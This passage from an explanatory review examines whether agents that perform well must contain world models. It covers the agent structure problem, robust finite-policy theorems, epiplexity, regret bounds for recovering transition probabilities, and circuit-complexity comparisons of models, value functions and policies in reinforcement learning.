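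Another commenter thought the distinction between algorithms and lookup tables mattered little. Nearly all real programs mix the two, and knowing which algorithm a program contains usually helps predict its behaviour more than knowing that it is not a table. Harwood replied that brains and language models face more possible inputs than they could ever store. A pure table of their size must therefore fail on some input that a rule would handle, so the two will eventually behave differently. These positions are compatible. A short program that succeeds in a very large number of cases must contain some rule, but the rule may be as simple as "take the last digit".

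### The agent structure problem

Harwood's bound came out of work on the more ambitious question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Scott Garrabrant asked this question in 2019, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it, according to *Agent structure problem* by Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical foundations of agency.

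Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* starts from the working hypothesis that an agent contains a world model that it updates from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values for choosing among those outcomes. This hypothesis goes further than the good regulator theorem and its repaired versions, which don't require an agent to store a world model and plan with it.

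Altair's method filters a large class of policies whose descriptions specify how each one works internally. It runs every policy in each of a varied class of environments, up to some time, and discards those that score below a threshold. Lookup tables survive this step, but they are long, so the method also discards every policy whose description exceeds some length. A compressed version of a table, if one exists, may survive, and its structure is then whatever regularity made the compression possible.

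The next step is to lengthen the runs, raise the required performance and lower the length limit. Altair hopes for a function that converts these three quantities into a minimum degree of agent structure for all the surviving policies, with that minimum approaching the maximum possible degree in the limit. Someone could then use a neural network's parameter count, running time and performance to calculate the minimum degree of agent structure it must have.

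A length limit shorter than an actual agent may leave no good policies. A performance threshold that keeps rising has the same effect, because only finitely many scores are possible by any given time. Altair therefore keeps the limit long enough for an agent and measures performance by its distance from the ideal.

Dovetail calls the agent structure problem a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair specifies what kinds of mathematical object it concerns but doesn't define the performance measure, the class of environments or the degree of agent structure, so it can't yet be proved or refuted. Altair allows that some family of policies may perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure. Dovetail would also welcome that result, because it considers agents more dangerous than other AI systems and the result would mean that useful systems need not be agents.

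The length filter may also fail to select for agents, because it favours any short program that does well, such as the left-wall rule in mazes without loops. More varied environments would eliminate that rule, but nobody has proved that the remaining programs would have world models. They would not need coherent preferences either. Altair points out that when performance is measured by expected utility, a policy can score well with a strategy that is far from satisfying the expected-utility axioms.

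### Policies that keep up with a growing world

Altair also suggested removing tables by enlarging the set of environments until a table has no row for the current situation. Winter Cross, a mathematician working with Dovetail, proved a theorem along these lines in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*.

Cross considers an endless sequence of finite environments. Each surrounds the previous one with a layer of new states that an agent starting in the old part can never enter. Each environment also has a finite list of goals, including all the earlier ones. A policy's performance is the sum of its probabilities of success over every pair of starting state and goal. The old pairs stay in the sum, so performance never falls as the environment grows. Cross calls a policy more robust if its performance rises faster. At best it rises as fast as the number of pairs, and at worst it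 stops rising.

A lookup table, in this setting, has finitely many rows and a default action for every other input. Each input includes the starting state, the goal and the history so far, so the rows can cover only a finite number of pairs of starting state and goal, say 5,000. On every other pair, the agent plays its default action throughout. However large the environment becomes, the table's performance can exceed the default action's by at most 5,000. In the long run, a finite table is therefore no more robust than its default action.

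The second half of the proof concerns finite automata. Any computer with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton, so this assumption excludes little. The automaton reads an input one symbol at a time, moving from state to state, and then takes the action attached to the state it ends in. Suppose it is more robust than every default action. It cannot then be equivalent to a table, and at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. (If only one action were, a finite table could list all the exceptions and use that action as the default.)

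Any infinite set of inputs must include some with more symbols than the automaton has states. While reading such an input, the automaton must revisit a state. So for each of the two actions, there is a loop it can repeat any number of times before giving that action. Cross calls these loops "classifying" cycles and counts them as distinct because they lead to different outputs, though they may share states.

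An automaton needs very little structure to have two loops. One that Cross draws has only two states, and takes one action if its input ends in 0 and another if it ends in 1. It has both loops because it stays in the first state while it reads 0s and in the second while it reads 1s, but it responds only to the latest symbol and predicts nothing. Cross describes the result as "a long way" from showing that a policy is an agent, and suggests that stronger assumptions about the environment might lead to world models or search.

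The theorem also has a gap, because it compares only rates of growth and ignores constant factors. Suppose that always turning left succeeds on 1% of the pairs in every environment. Its performance then grows at the same rate as a perfect policy's, so no policy counts as more robust and the theorem does not apply. The inequality for tables supports a stronger claim. If a policy's lead over every default action grows without limit, the policy cannot be a table, even if its performance and theirs grow at the same rate. Cross notes that the proof also works for a fixed environment with an ever longer list of goals, and that a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack of memory to their finite states. The result has not yet been extended to Turing machines.

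### What a limited observer has to learn

A short program can also be uselessly slow. One commenter on Harwood's post imagined a program that can check an answer but has no method of finding one, so it tries every possible answer in turn. It scores very well on description length, but a machine with limited time could not run it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much structure an observer with limited time can find in data. Let X be the data, drawn at random from some source. Consider every program P that can both calculate the probability of any possible data and generate samples, within a time limit T. An observer can use P to compress X. The cost is the length of the program, |P|, plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help, which average E[log2(1/P(X))]. Let P* be the program with the lowest total cost. Then

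- epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program;
- time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log2(1/P*(X))], the part of the data that the best program cannot predict.

A long run of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the flips better than one that treats every outcome as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

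A pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string, shows why the time limit matters. If the generator is strong, no polynomial-time test can reliably tell its output from coin flips. Suppose a 1,000-bit seed produces a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, and would find at most 1,000 bits of information in the string. For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly every bit of the output counts as random and that the epiplexity hardly exceeds a constant. Such an observer gains nothing by using memory to store the string's structure.

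Simple worlds can also contain more structure for a limited observer than for an unlimited one. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a complete rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, as if the outcome were random. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and steadily, and their estimated epiplexity was high.

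An observer with enough time can predict rule 54 using a short program that applies the rule repeatedly, but one with less time needs shortcuts. The rule produces gliders, which are patterns that travel along the row. A program can skip steps by recognising gliders and storing what happens when they collide. This information takes up space and does not appear in the eight-bit rule.

To test this, Finzi and colleagues extended the prediction to 64 steps and compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that first wrote out every fourth row. At low compute the direct models did better, and the epiplexity rose as compute increased. Past a threshold the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. The experiment measured only prediction and code length, so it is an inference that the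 longer programs contained gliders.

The theory is weaker than the experimental evidence. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They call this a very modest amount. They haven't proved that the Game of Life contains extra structure of this kind for limited observers, though they expect it does.

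The extra structure is easier to identify in another of their experiments. A program generates a sequence of 512 symbols from a table that gives the probability of each symbol following each of the others. The model sees the table with some entries deleted, then the sequence. To predict well, it must use the probabilities it can see and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The trained models predicted as well as a method that does both, although the generating program never estimates anything. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, where the author can choose the culprit first but the reader has to work out who it is from the clues.

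Finzi and colleagues also found some evidence that such structure is reusable. They trained models on chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, which could be worked out by applying the moves in order. The second gave the final position first, and the model had to predict the moves that had led to it. With enough compute, the second format left more of the data unpredictable but also produced higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, models from the two formats did equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained on the second were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage in a position. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee such transfer, because it measures how much structure a model has acquired, not whether that structure is relevant to a new task.

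### From predictors to agents

Epiplexity is defined for observers whose task is to predict, but an agent may not need to predict much. The wall-follower has no world model and doesn't represent the exit as a goal, even though it is a rule rather than a lookup table. It is short and fast, so limits on memory and time give no reason to replace it. Compression produces a world model only if the shortest adequate program for the agent's tasks contains one.

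A shortage of time can even favour less planning. An unlimited player could play perfect chess with a short program that uses the rules as a complete world model and searches every line of play to the end. Finzi and colleagues contrast this program with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's neural network has tens of millions of parameters. AlphaZero also uses the rules to search, but it has time for only a tiny fraction of the possible lines, and the network's learned evaluations make up for much of the missing search. These evaluations are reusable because they apply to new positions. They estimate who is winning rather than predict what follows from a move, so the time limit has added structure to the program without adding to its world model.

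Showing that an agent has too little memory for a lookup table therefore does not prove that it has a world model. The theorems that do prove this assume that the agent performs well on varied tasks, and they do not require its program to be short. Nayebi, for example, proves that an agent with low average regret under uncertainty must have a world model.

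## How much performance, on how many tasks, a world-model theorem needs

A theorem that assumes only good performance applies to every agent that performs well, whatever machine it runs on. This supports a position between the two opposed views. If an agent's regret (its shortfall from the unbounded optimum's score, as a fraction of that score) is small on a broad enough family of tasks, an outsider can recover a world model from its behaviour, whether or not its compute is limited. Whether this conclusion applies to the best program for a limited machine depends on how small the regret must be, on how many tasks, and on whether any program the machine can run achieves it.

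### Either-or goals

*General agents contain world models* considers an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these transition probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 of them.

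The agent's policy takes a goal as input. A simple goal names some states or actions and specifies whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and the length of a sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also join several sequences with "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot's best choice is to start on the option that is more likely to succeed.

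Two numbers, *n* and δ, describe how good the agent is. On every goal of depth *n* or less, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve. The paper calls such an agent "bounded", which refers to its regret, not its computation. Its policy may depend on the whole history and take any amount of time to compute. An agent on a small computer counts as bounded only if it meets the same success requirement.

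The proof shows how an outsider can work out a transition probability by setting goals. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. The outsider sets the robot a goal for ten pushes, and the robot's first action commits it to getting either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. If *r* is 2, "more than *r*" is better, with a 62% chance of success. If *r* is 3, "at most *r*" is better, with a 65% chance. An optimal robot therefore switches options when *r* reaches 3, the median number of openings. Only probabilities between about 0.26 and 0.36 give a median of 3, so the outsider has learned roughly how often the door opens from the robot's first actions alone. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to 0.296 to 0.306.

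A robot with some regret may choose the worse option when the two are nearly as good as each other. This happens for values of *r* near the median, over a range that grows in proportion to √n. Dividing by the *n* pushes leaves an error that shrinks as 1/√n. The paper's bound on the error of the estimate P̂ is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error is at most 0.068. An agent with a δ of 0.9 gets the same guarantee when *n* is 901, so even a very unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if its regret stays within δ on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the first agent's error bound is 0.0047, almost five times P.

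Depth matters because short goals require much less knowledge. To reach a given state at the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. The paper proves that even an optimal policy for such goals gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

The either-or goals also give a small machine a reason to store a model. With *n* = 100, a lookup table needs 101 yes-or-no answers for each of the 2,000 transitions, or 202,000 bits. For each transition, an optimal agent's answers switch only once, so seven bits are enough to record where, for a total of 14,000 bits. These records form a table of approximate transition probabilities. The saving depends on the choice of goals, which were chosen for the proof because they reveal those probabilities.

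### From the worst case to the average

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can meet a limit on regret for goals of every depth, if its choices are deterministic and depend only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough for the agent to do worse. Compounding errors help explain why. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each of 100 independent steps has 37% of the best possible chance of completing them all, and after 459 steps it has less than 1%. A limited agent can still satisfy the recovery theorem at some fixed depth, but the guarantee doesn't extend to deeper goals.

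The theorem's assumption may also be stronger than necessary. The proof uses only *n* goals for each transition, a tiny fraction of all the goals of that depth. *General agents contain world models* also reports an experiment with agents that violated the assumption. They learned from random exploration in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every depth tested they failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's worst-case bound puts no limit on the error. The models recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the depth at which the agents kept their average regret low.

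Nayebi proves a theorem about average regret, which also covers agents that choose at random. The argument starts with a single bet. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. An agent that picks the worse option a tenth of the time succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, so its regret is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067. In general, if the two chances add up to 1 and the better one is 1/2 + m, then

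regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m),

where *w* is the probability of picking the worse option. Low regret therefore forces an agent to get clear-cut bets mostly right, but it hardly constrains bets that are close to a coin toss.

Nayebi applies this to the same either-or goals, "at most *k*" or "more than *k*" successes in *n* attempts. The outsider adds up the probabilities with which the agent chooses "more than *k*", for every *k* from 0 to *n*, then subtracts a half and divides by *n*. For an optimal agent the sum is the median number of successes, so the result is close to P. Let δ̄ be the agent's regret averaged equally over all transitions and all values of *k*. Then for any margin γ between 0 and 1/2, the average error of the estimates is at most

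t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The first term allows for bets closer than the margin γ, and the second for mistakes on the rest.

With γ = 0.25, *t* is √3 and *c* is 2/3. If *n* is 400 and average regret is 0.05, the first term is 1.732/20 = 0.087 and the second is 0.05/(2/3) = 0.075. The average error is then at most about 0.16, plus the term of order 1/*n*, which the constants in Nayebi's proof keep below 0.01. If *n* is 1, the bound is useless because the first term alone is 1.73 and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

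Longer goals shrink the first term of the bound but not the second. If average regret is 0.05, the bound never falls below about 0.05, even with the best choice of γ and no matter how large *n* is, because an agent can know nothing about a twentieth of the transitions and still have low regret on average.

A regret of 0.05 can also be too large to show that an agent has a world model. The probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 20 states the average transition probability is 0.05. Suppose an agent bets on "at most *k*" for every transition. Most transitions are rare, so this is usually the right bet, and the agent's average regret is below 0.05. It therefore satisfies the theorem's premise in the example above, even though it ignores its environment. The outsider's formula then estimates every probability as zero. The average error is 0.05, which is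 within the bound of 0.16, but the estimates are useless as a model. For 20 states, regret has to be well below 0.05 for the theorem to be informative. With a regret of 0.005 and *n* = 10,000, a sharper version of Nayebi's bound gives an average error of at most about 0.015. The worst-case theorem excludes this agent because, on common transitions, the agent loses bets that it could almost certainly have won.

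### What an agent with partial information must remember

When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, Nayebi replaces transitions with tests. A test prescribes a sequence of actions, and the agent bets on whether the observations that follow will fall in a given set. If average regret is 0.05 and half the tests have odds of at least 75 to 25, the agent can bet the wrong way on at most 15% of those tests, on average. Here Nayebi does guard against agents that always make the same bet, by requiring that "yes" be clearly right on some share of the tests and "no" on another.

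Good bets of this kind don't always reveal the probabilities. If a hidden bit is 0 with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another, the best bet on every test about the bit is the same in both worlds. Nayebi recovers the probabilities by letting the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, much as von Neumann used lotteries to measure utility. With ten different lotteries for each test and an average regret of 0.01, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.15.

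Another theorem concerns memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation and leave the agent's memory in the same state, but on some test "yes" is at least 75% likely to be correct after one history and "no" is at least 75% likely to be correct after the other. The agent cannot tell the histories apart, so it bets "yes" with the same probability *q* after both. Its chances of betting on the less likely answer are therefore 1 − q and q, which add up to 1. With γ = 0.25, a chance *w* of betting on the less likely answer adds at least 2w/3 to regret, so the average regret over the two histories is at least 1/3. If 30% of randomly drawn pairs and tests meet these conditions, overall regret is at least 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1.

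The inequality implies that an agent whose regret on these pairs is below 0.1 cannot have a memory that merges this many histories that need opposite confident bets. It also implies that if a machine's memory is so small that every program merges at least this many, no program for it can get regret below 0.1. The second case applies to the agent with one bit of memory and three signals whenever the two signals it merges call for different actions.

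An agent can merge histories that no test distinguishes without doing worse on the tests. Nayebi proves that if two agents both approach zero regret on the same tests, and neither keeps any distinction the tests don't require, their memory states match one to one. Scarce memory is a reason to drop unneeded distinctions, so this result fits limited agents better than most results do. But it covers only the distinctions the tests require, and a narrow set of tests may require very few.

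### Random choices, hidden states and shorter goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* keeps the worst-case condition but extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their regret is below 1/2. An agent that chooses between the two halves of an either-or goal by coin toss can succeed half the time, so its regret on these goals is never above 1/2, yet its choices contain no information about the environment.

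The extension to hidden states covers even a robot with no working sensors, because the goals refer to the true state of the environment, and the robot can achieve a goal without detecting that it has done so. If it moves at random for long enough, it will eventually make all the attempts that the goal requires. The only decision that matters is its first, between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*", and to choose well it must already have the odds of the transition being tested. If the goals refer to observations instead, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent needs no information about the transitions. The proof also sets no time limit. The paper warns that the result might fail if delay carried a penalty, which is a serious gap for agents with limited time.

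The paper also shortens the goals. In the formal language of the original proof, "at most 10 successes in 20 attempts" is a list of all 616,666 acceptable orders of successes and failures. Each new goal offers a choice between two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. For the door that opens with probability 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to a single success, but prefers a single success to four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices place the door's probability of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, and the length of each goal grows only in proportion to *n*, so a machine too small to read the original goals could still read these.

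### Models of part of the world

Even when an agent is competent in only part of its environment, a theorem can show that it has a model of that part. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) restricts the theorem to affordances, the combinations of state and action in which the action reliably has its intended effect. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to the block but not for one across the room. The paper proves that a competent agent's policy encodes a model of its affordances, but doesn't claim that it encodes a model of the rest of the environment.

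Their agent must usually come within ζ of the best possible chance of success, but may miss this target on a fraction δ of tasks. The error has a typical scale of

½ × √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))).

With ζ = 0.1 and *n* = 100, this is 0.055. If the agent misses its target on at most 5% of tasks, the chance that the error for a given transition exceeds 0.105 is less than 3%.

A partial model can also save computation for an agent that does plan. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of 10 actions, and the agent can choose from 20 actions at each step. Random search needs about 20^10 attempts, or ten trillion. If the model leaves only 5 actions at each step, search needs about 5^10, or ten million. But if the model wrongly excludes an action that the task requires, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small probability of being tried.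 They prove that, in this example, an adaptive version of this method needs at most about 63 times as many attempts as the best fixed probability.

An experiment tested this idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move three blocks together, with a language model predicting the results of actions. When a language model also selected the usable actions, the arm finished in 5 steps on average. Without that filter, it had not finished after 10. The filtered search made 43 calls to the language model, compared with 40 without the filter, because choosing the actions also took calls. When an ordinary program supplied the correct list of usable actions, the number fell to 16. Averaged over only four runs, the results show that a partial model can reduce the compute needed for planning. Every agent in the experiment planned, so it could not show that planning is necessary.

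Lu and colleagues go further and treat each transition separately. If an agent does well on goals that depend on only one transition, its choices determine that transition's probability with an error of order 1/*n* plus a term proportional to δ. For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 100 and δ = 0.01, the error bound is about 0.008, compared with 0.07 from the original theorem. An agent can therefore know a few bottlenecks accurately, such as a locked door on the only route to the goal, and be wrong about everything else.

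Their procedure for finding these transitions checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. This makes the procedure a way to audit an agent's knowledge rather than to learn about the world from the agent. They also prove that the check is necessary. When an agent does badly, there is always a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour looks good, and an observer who assumed that the agent was competent might recover that model.

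One experiment used a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reached the key and the door by near-optimal routes but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. Because it planned its routes on a model it had built from limited experience, the result supports using the check to find where a model is reliable. The experiment did not test whether an agent could do as well without a model.

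### Where the best feasible program falls outside the theorems

A narrow family of tasks requires little information about the environment, as the case of a single task shows. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that maximises one reward, which depends on the state. If an observer initially knows nothing about the environment, learning the optimal policy gives them exactly n × log2(m) bits of information about it, where *n* is the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, while a full model consists of 1,900 independent numbers.

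The proof relies on symmetry. There are 5^20 policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of actions can turn any environment where a given policy is best into one where another policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and learning which is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of 5^20. That is about 46 bits of information, just enough to record one action for each state, so the result doesn't show that an agent with a single goal needs to store more than that table. Harwood and colleagues give every possible environment equal weight. In a more regular class of environments, the optimal policy may contain even less information. For loop-free mazes, for example, the rule of following the left wall contains no information about the layout.

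A broad task family creates the opposite problem, because the best program a machine can run may have high regret. The agent with one bit of memory is a bounded optimum, but its regret is 1/3. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter scores 0.25 where an unlimited machine would score at least 0.7, so its regret is at least 64%. An environment with a million states and ten actions has ten trillion transition probabilities, and storing just one bit for each would take 1.25 terabytes. A machine with less memory can do well on goals about all of them only if the environment has regularities that let it store them in less space.

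If regret were measured against the best feasible program, every bounded optimum would have zero regret by definition, but the proofs would no longer work. The proofs rely on inferring which option is more likely to succeed from the agent's choice. That inference requires the agent to do nearly as well as one with unlimited compute, which a bounded optimum may not do.

High regret does not show that an agent lacks a model either. An agent may have an accurate model but too little time to plan with it, and its choices would then look like those of an agent without one. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that its method can underestimate what such an agent knows, and that studies of a network's internal activations may find knowledge that its behaviour does not reveal.

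### A recoverable model may go unused

*General agents contain world models* acknowledges that an agent that meets all the conditions may never use the recoverable model to plan. An outsider would recover the same probabilities whether the agent used the 202,000-bit table of answers to either-or goals or a program that works out the odds.

The difference hardly matters for an agent with unlimited computation, because it could question its own policy, recover the model and plan with it. A limited agent has to use some of its computation on each step. Recovering one probability with *n* = 100 can take about a hundred questions, or seven if the agent is optimal and the questioner halves the range each time. Recovering all 2,000 takes between 14,000 and 200,000 questions, and the agent would still have to plan. According to the paper, an accurate model is enough, in principle, to find a good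 policy for any well-defined goal, but a limited agent may be unable to do so in time.

Even if the transition probabilities are recovered exactly, they do not in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with a case like the following. Suppose a coin toss decides the next state. In one world, the agent's action has no effect, and in another, one of its two actions reverses the coin. Either action leads to heads half the time in both worlds, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent takes the first action and gets heads, the second action would also have given heads in the world where actions have no effect, and tails in the other.

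## Whether memory or time is the scarcer resource

An agent with a world model can choose by predicting what each available action would lead to, but this takes time at every decision. An agent that has already stored which action to take can act at once, but it needs memory to store this. The two views about world models differ mainly on which limit matters more. The argument for compression assumes that memory runs out first, and the argument for lookup and heuristics assumes that time does.

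Suppose an agent chooses among 4 actions and looks 10 moves ahead. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, sequences of 10 actions, so comparing them all takes about a million evaluations per decision. If 20 bits describe the state of the world, there are also 1,048,576 possible states. A table of the best action for each state needs two bits per row, or 262 kilobytes, and the agent can look up an action in one step. The agent can fill the table by working backwards from the last move, which takes 10 passes over all the states, checking 4 actions in each state. That is as much work as 40 searches, so the table saves time if the agent makes more than 40 decisions.

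If 60 bits describe the state, the table has about 10^18 rows and would fill 288,000 terabytes, which is 16,000 times the size of the seven-piece chess tablebases and more than any ordinary machine could store. The search still takes about a million evaluations, because it only examines situations the agent could reach in the next 10 moves. So only the planner can run in this larger world, although it was wasteful in the small one. But if the agent has time for only 1,000 evaluations per decision, it cannot finish a search even 5 moves deep, and it needs some mixture of stored knowledge and planning.

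*From Grind to Grasp* describes a simple case in which information and time trade off at a fixed rate. A program must find a secret string of 20 bits and can recognise it only by testing candidates, so it may need 1,048,576 tests. Each bit the program is given halves the number of candidates, so 1,024 remain if it has 10 bits and one remains if it has all 20.

This rate applies to blind search, and a better method can save time without storing more answers. Another of the paper's examples is a cellular automaton like those that Finzi and colleagues used, in which a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of itself and its right-hand neighbour is on now. Directly simulating one cell's state after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates. But the cell will be on if exactly one of itself and the cell 1,024 places to its right was on at the start. A program that uses this shortcut only has to find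 those two cells and compare them. Discovering the shortcut also takes work, but a model that contains it is small and fast.

### Simple rules, complicated answers

Several theorems show that in some worlds a model takes far less space than stored answers. In each of these worlds, the model consists of a transition rule, which gives the next state for every state and action, and a reward rule, which gives the payoff. The optimal value function gives the highest total reward obtainable from each state. Many learning programs store a version called the Q-function, which gives the total for each action in each state, so the agent can take the action with the highest number.

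Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a world whose state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. One action, "shift", moves every digit one place to the left and drops the first. The other, "shift and add", does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H is roughly the number of steps ahead at which rewards still matter. The reward at each step is about 1 if the first digit is 1. Ignoring carries, adding 2^−H flips the digit that has just moved into place H. That digit later reaches the front, so the best policy is to add exactly when the digit in place H + 1 is 0, which turns that digit into a 1.

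On a graph, each action's transition rule consists of at most three straight lines. The best policy switches back and forth between the two actions and has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is about two million when H is 20. Dong and colleagues consider networks that also compute functions made of straight pieces. They prove that a network with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many neurons, as H grows, to earn 92% of the best possible reward.

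Planning reduces what such a network has to store. Suppose the agent uses the model to look *k* steps ahead and a stored Q-function for everything after that. Dong and colleagues prove that a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is then enough for optimal play. With H = 20 and *k* = 10, the number of pieces falls from about two million to 2,048. But a planner that tries every sequence takes about 2^10 times as long, so time grows by the same factor that storage shrinks, as in the search for the secret string.

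The number of straight pieces is a measure suited to this type of network, but it can make an easy policy look hard. A computer that stores the state in binary can play perfectly by reading one digit, without the model or a table of two million rows.

### Switching off lamps in pairs

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) used a more general measure, based on Boolean circuits, in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path through it, which is the time the circuit takes if all gates at the same level work at once. AC⁰ is the class of functions that can be computed by circuits with a fixed depth, a size that grows at most polynomially with the number of input bits, and gates that may have any number of inputs.

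Some very simple functions are outside AC⁰. In 1984 Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that no circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Zhu and colleagues built a decision problem around this theorem. One can picture the problem as a row of *n* lamps. At each of *n* steps the agent names two lamps, *i* and *j*, and the world flips both. If the agent names the same lamp twice, nothing changes. The reward for a step is 1 if all the lamps are off and 0 otherwise.

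The model fits in a small, shallow circuit. Lamp *k* changes if exactly one of *i* and *j* equals *k*. The agent names a lamp with about log₂ *n* bits, so one AND gate, with NOT gates on some of its inputs, can check whether those bits encode *k*. A few more gates combine the checks for *i* and *j* with the lamp's present state. Each lamp has its own such circuit, and these run in parallel, so the depth doesn't grow with the number of lamps. The reward rule needs one NOT gate per lamp and a single AND gate.

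No shallow circuit of polynomial size can compute the value function. Flipping two different lamps changes the number lit by two or leaves it the same, so an odd number stays odd. If the number is even, the agent can switch the lamps off in pairs and then collect rewards, but if it is odd, the agent can never switch them all off. The optimal value is therefore above zero exactly when the number of lit lamps is even. If such a circuit could compute the value, adding an OR gate to check whether any output bit was 1 and a NOT gate to reverse the result would let it compute parity, which the theorem of 1984 rules out.

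An agent can nevertheless play this game perfectly without knowing the value. At each step it names the first and last lit lamps, or the same lamp twice if none is lit. If the number of lit lamps is even, this switches off two at a time, which is as fast as the rules allow. If the number is odd, every policy scores zero. This rule also fits in AC⁰, because a lamp is the first one lit if it is on and all those before it are off. The agent doesn't predict anything or count the lamps. The construction shows that value functions can be hard to represent, but it gives no reason for an agent to store a model.

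Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to a wider family of problems based on the majority function, which determines whether more than half of the input bits are 1. In these problems the agent must change a string of bits into a target string. A counter points to one bit at a time, and the agent either flips that bit or moves the counter on. The value depends on how many bits are wrong, and counting them is too hard for AC⁰. But the proof contains an optimal policy that requires no counting, in which the agent flips the current bit if it is wrong and otherwise moves the counter on.

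### A small model can be slow to use

In the examples so far, a good policy was easy to represent even though the value function was not. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, found problems in which the policy is also hard to represent. They also argue that the gap in the majority problems is small. The functions these problems need are in TC⁰, the class formed by adding majority gates to AC⁰, and ordinary neural networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many neurons can compute them.

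Their main example uses logical formulas. A formula has *n* clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three conditions holds, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false". The agent sees the formula and first chooses whether to give up, for a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or to try. If it tries, it sets the variables to true or false one at a time, and earns 1 if every clause is true and 0 if not. The model is in AC⁰, because setting a variable and checking a finished assignment are both easy. But the best first action is to try if some assignment makes the whole formula true, and to give up otherwise. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

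This example shows a gap in the inference from small models to planning, because a compact model is of little use if the agent takes too long to work out what to do from it. With 60 variables, a planner that tries every assignment may have to check about 10^18 of them. A cleverer planner can often do much better, but it is commonly believed that no planner is fast on every formula. The agent can't store the answers instead, because there are far too many formulas.

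Policy size and planning time are linked in general, because any program that runs for *T* steps can be unrolled into a circuit whose size is at most polynomial in *T*. A planner together with its model is such a program. If planning is fast, the policy has a circuit of reasonable size, though perhaps a deep one. If every circuit for the optimal policy is exponentially large, planning from the model must take exponentially long. A model can shorten the policy's description, but it can't make a hard policy easy to compute. Feng and Zhong treat the difficulty of planning as a separate source of error and leave it out of their comparison.

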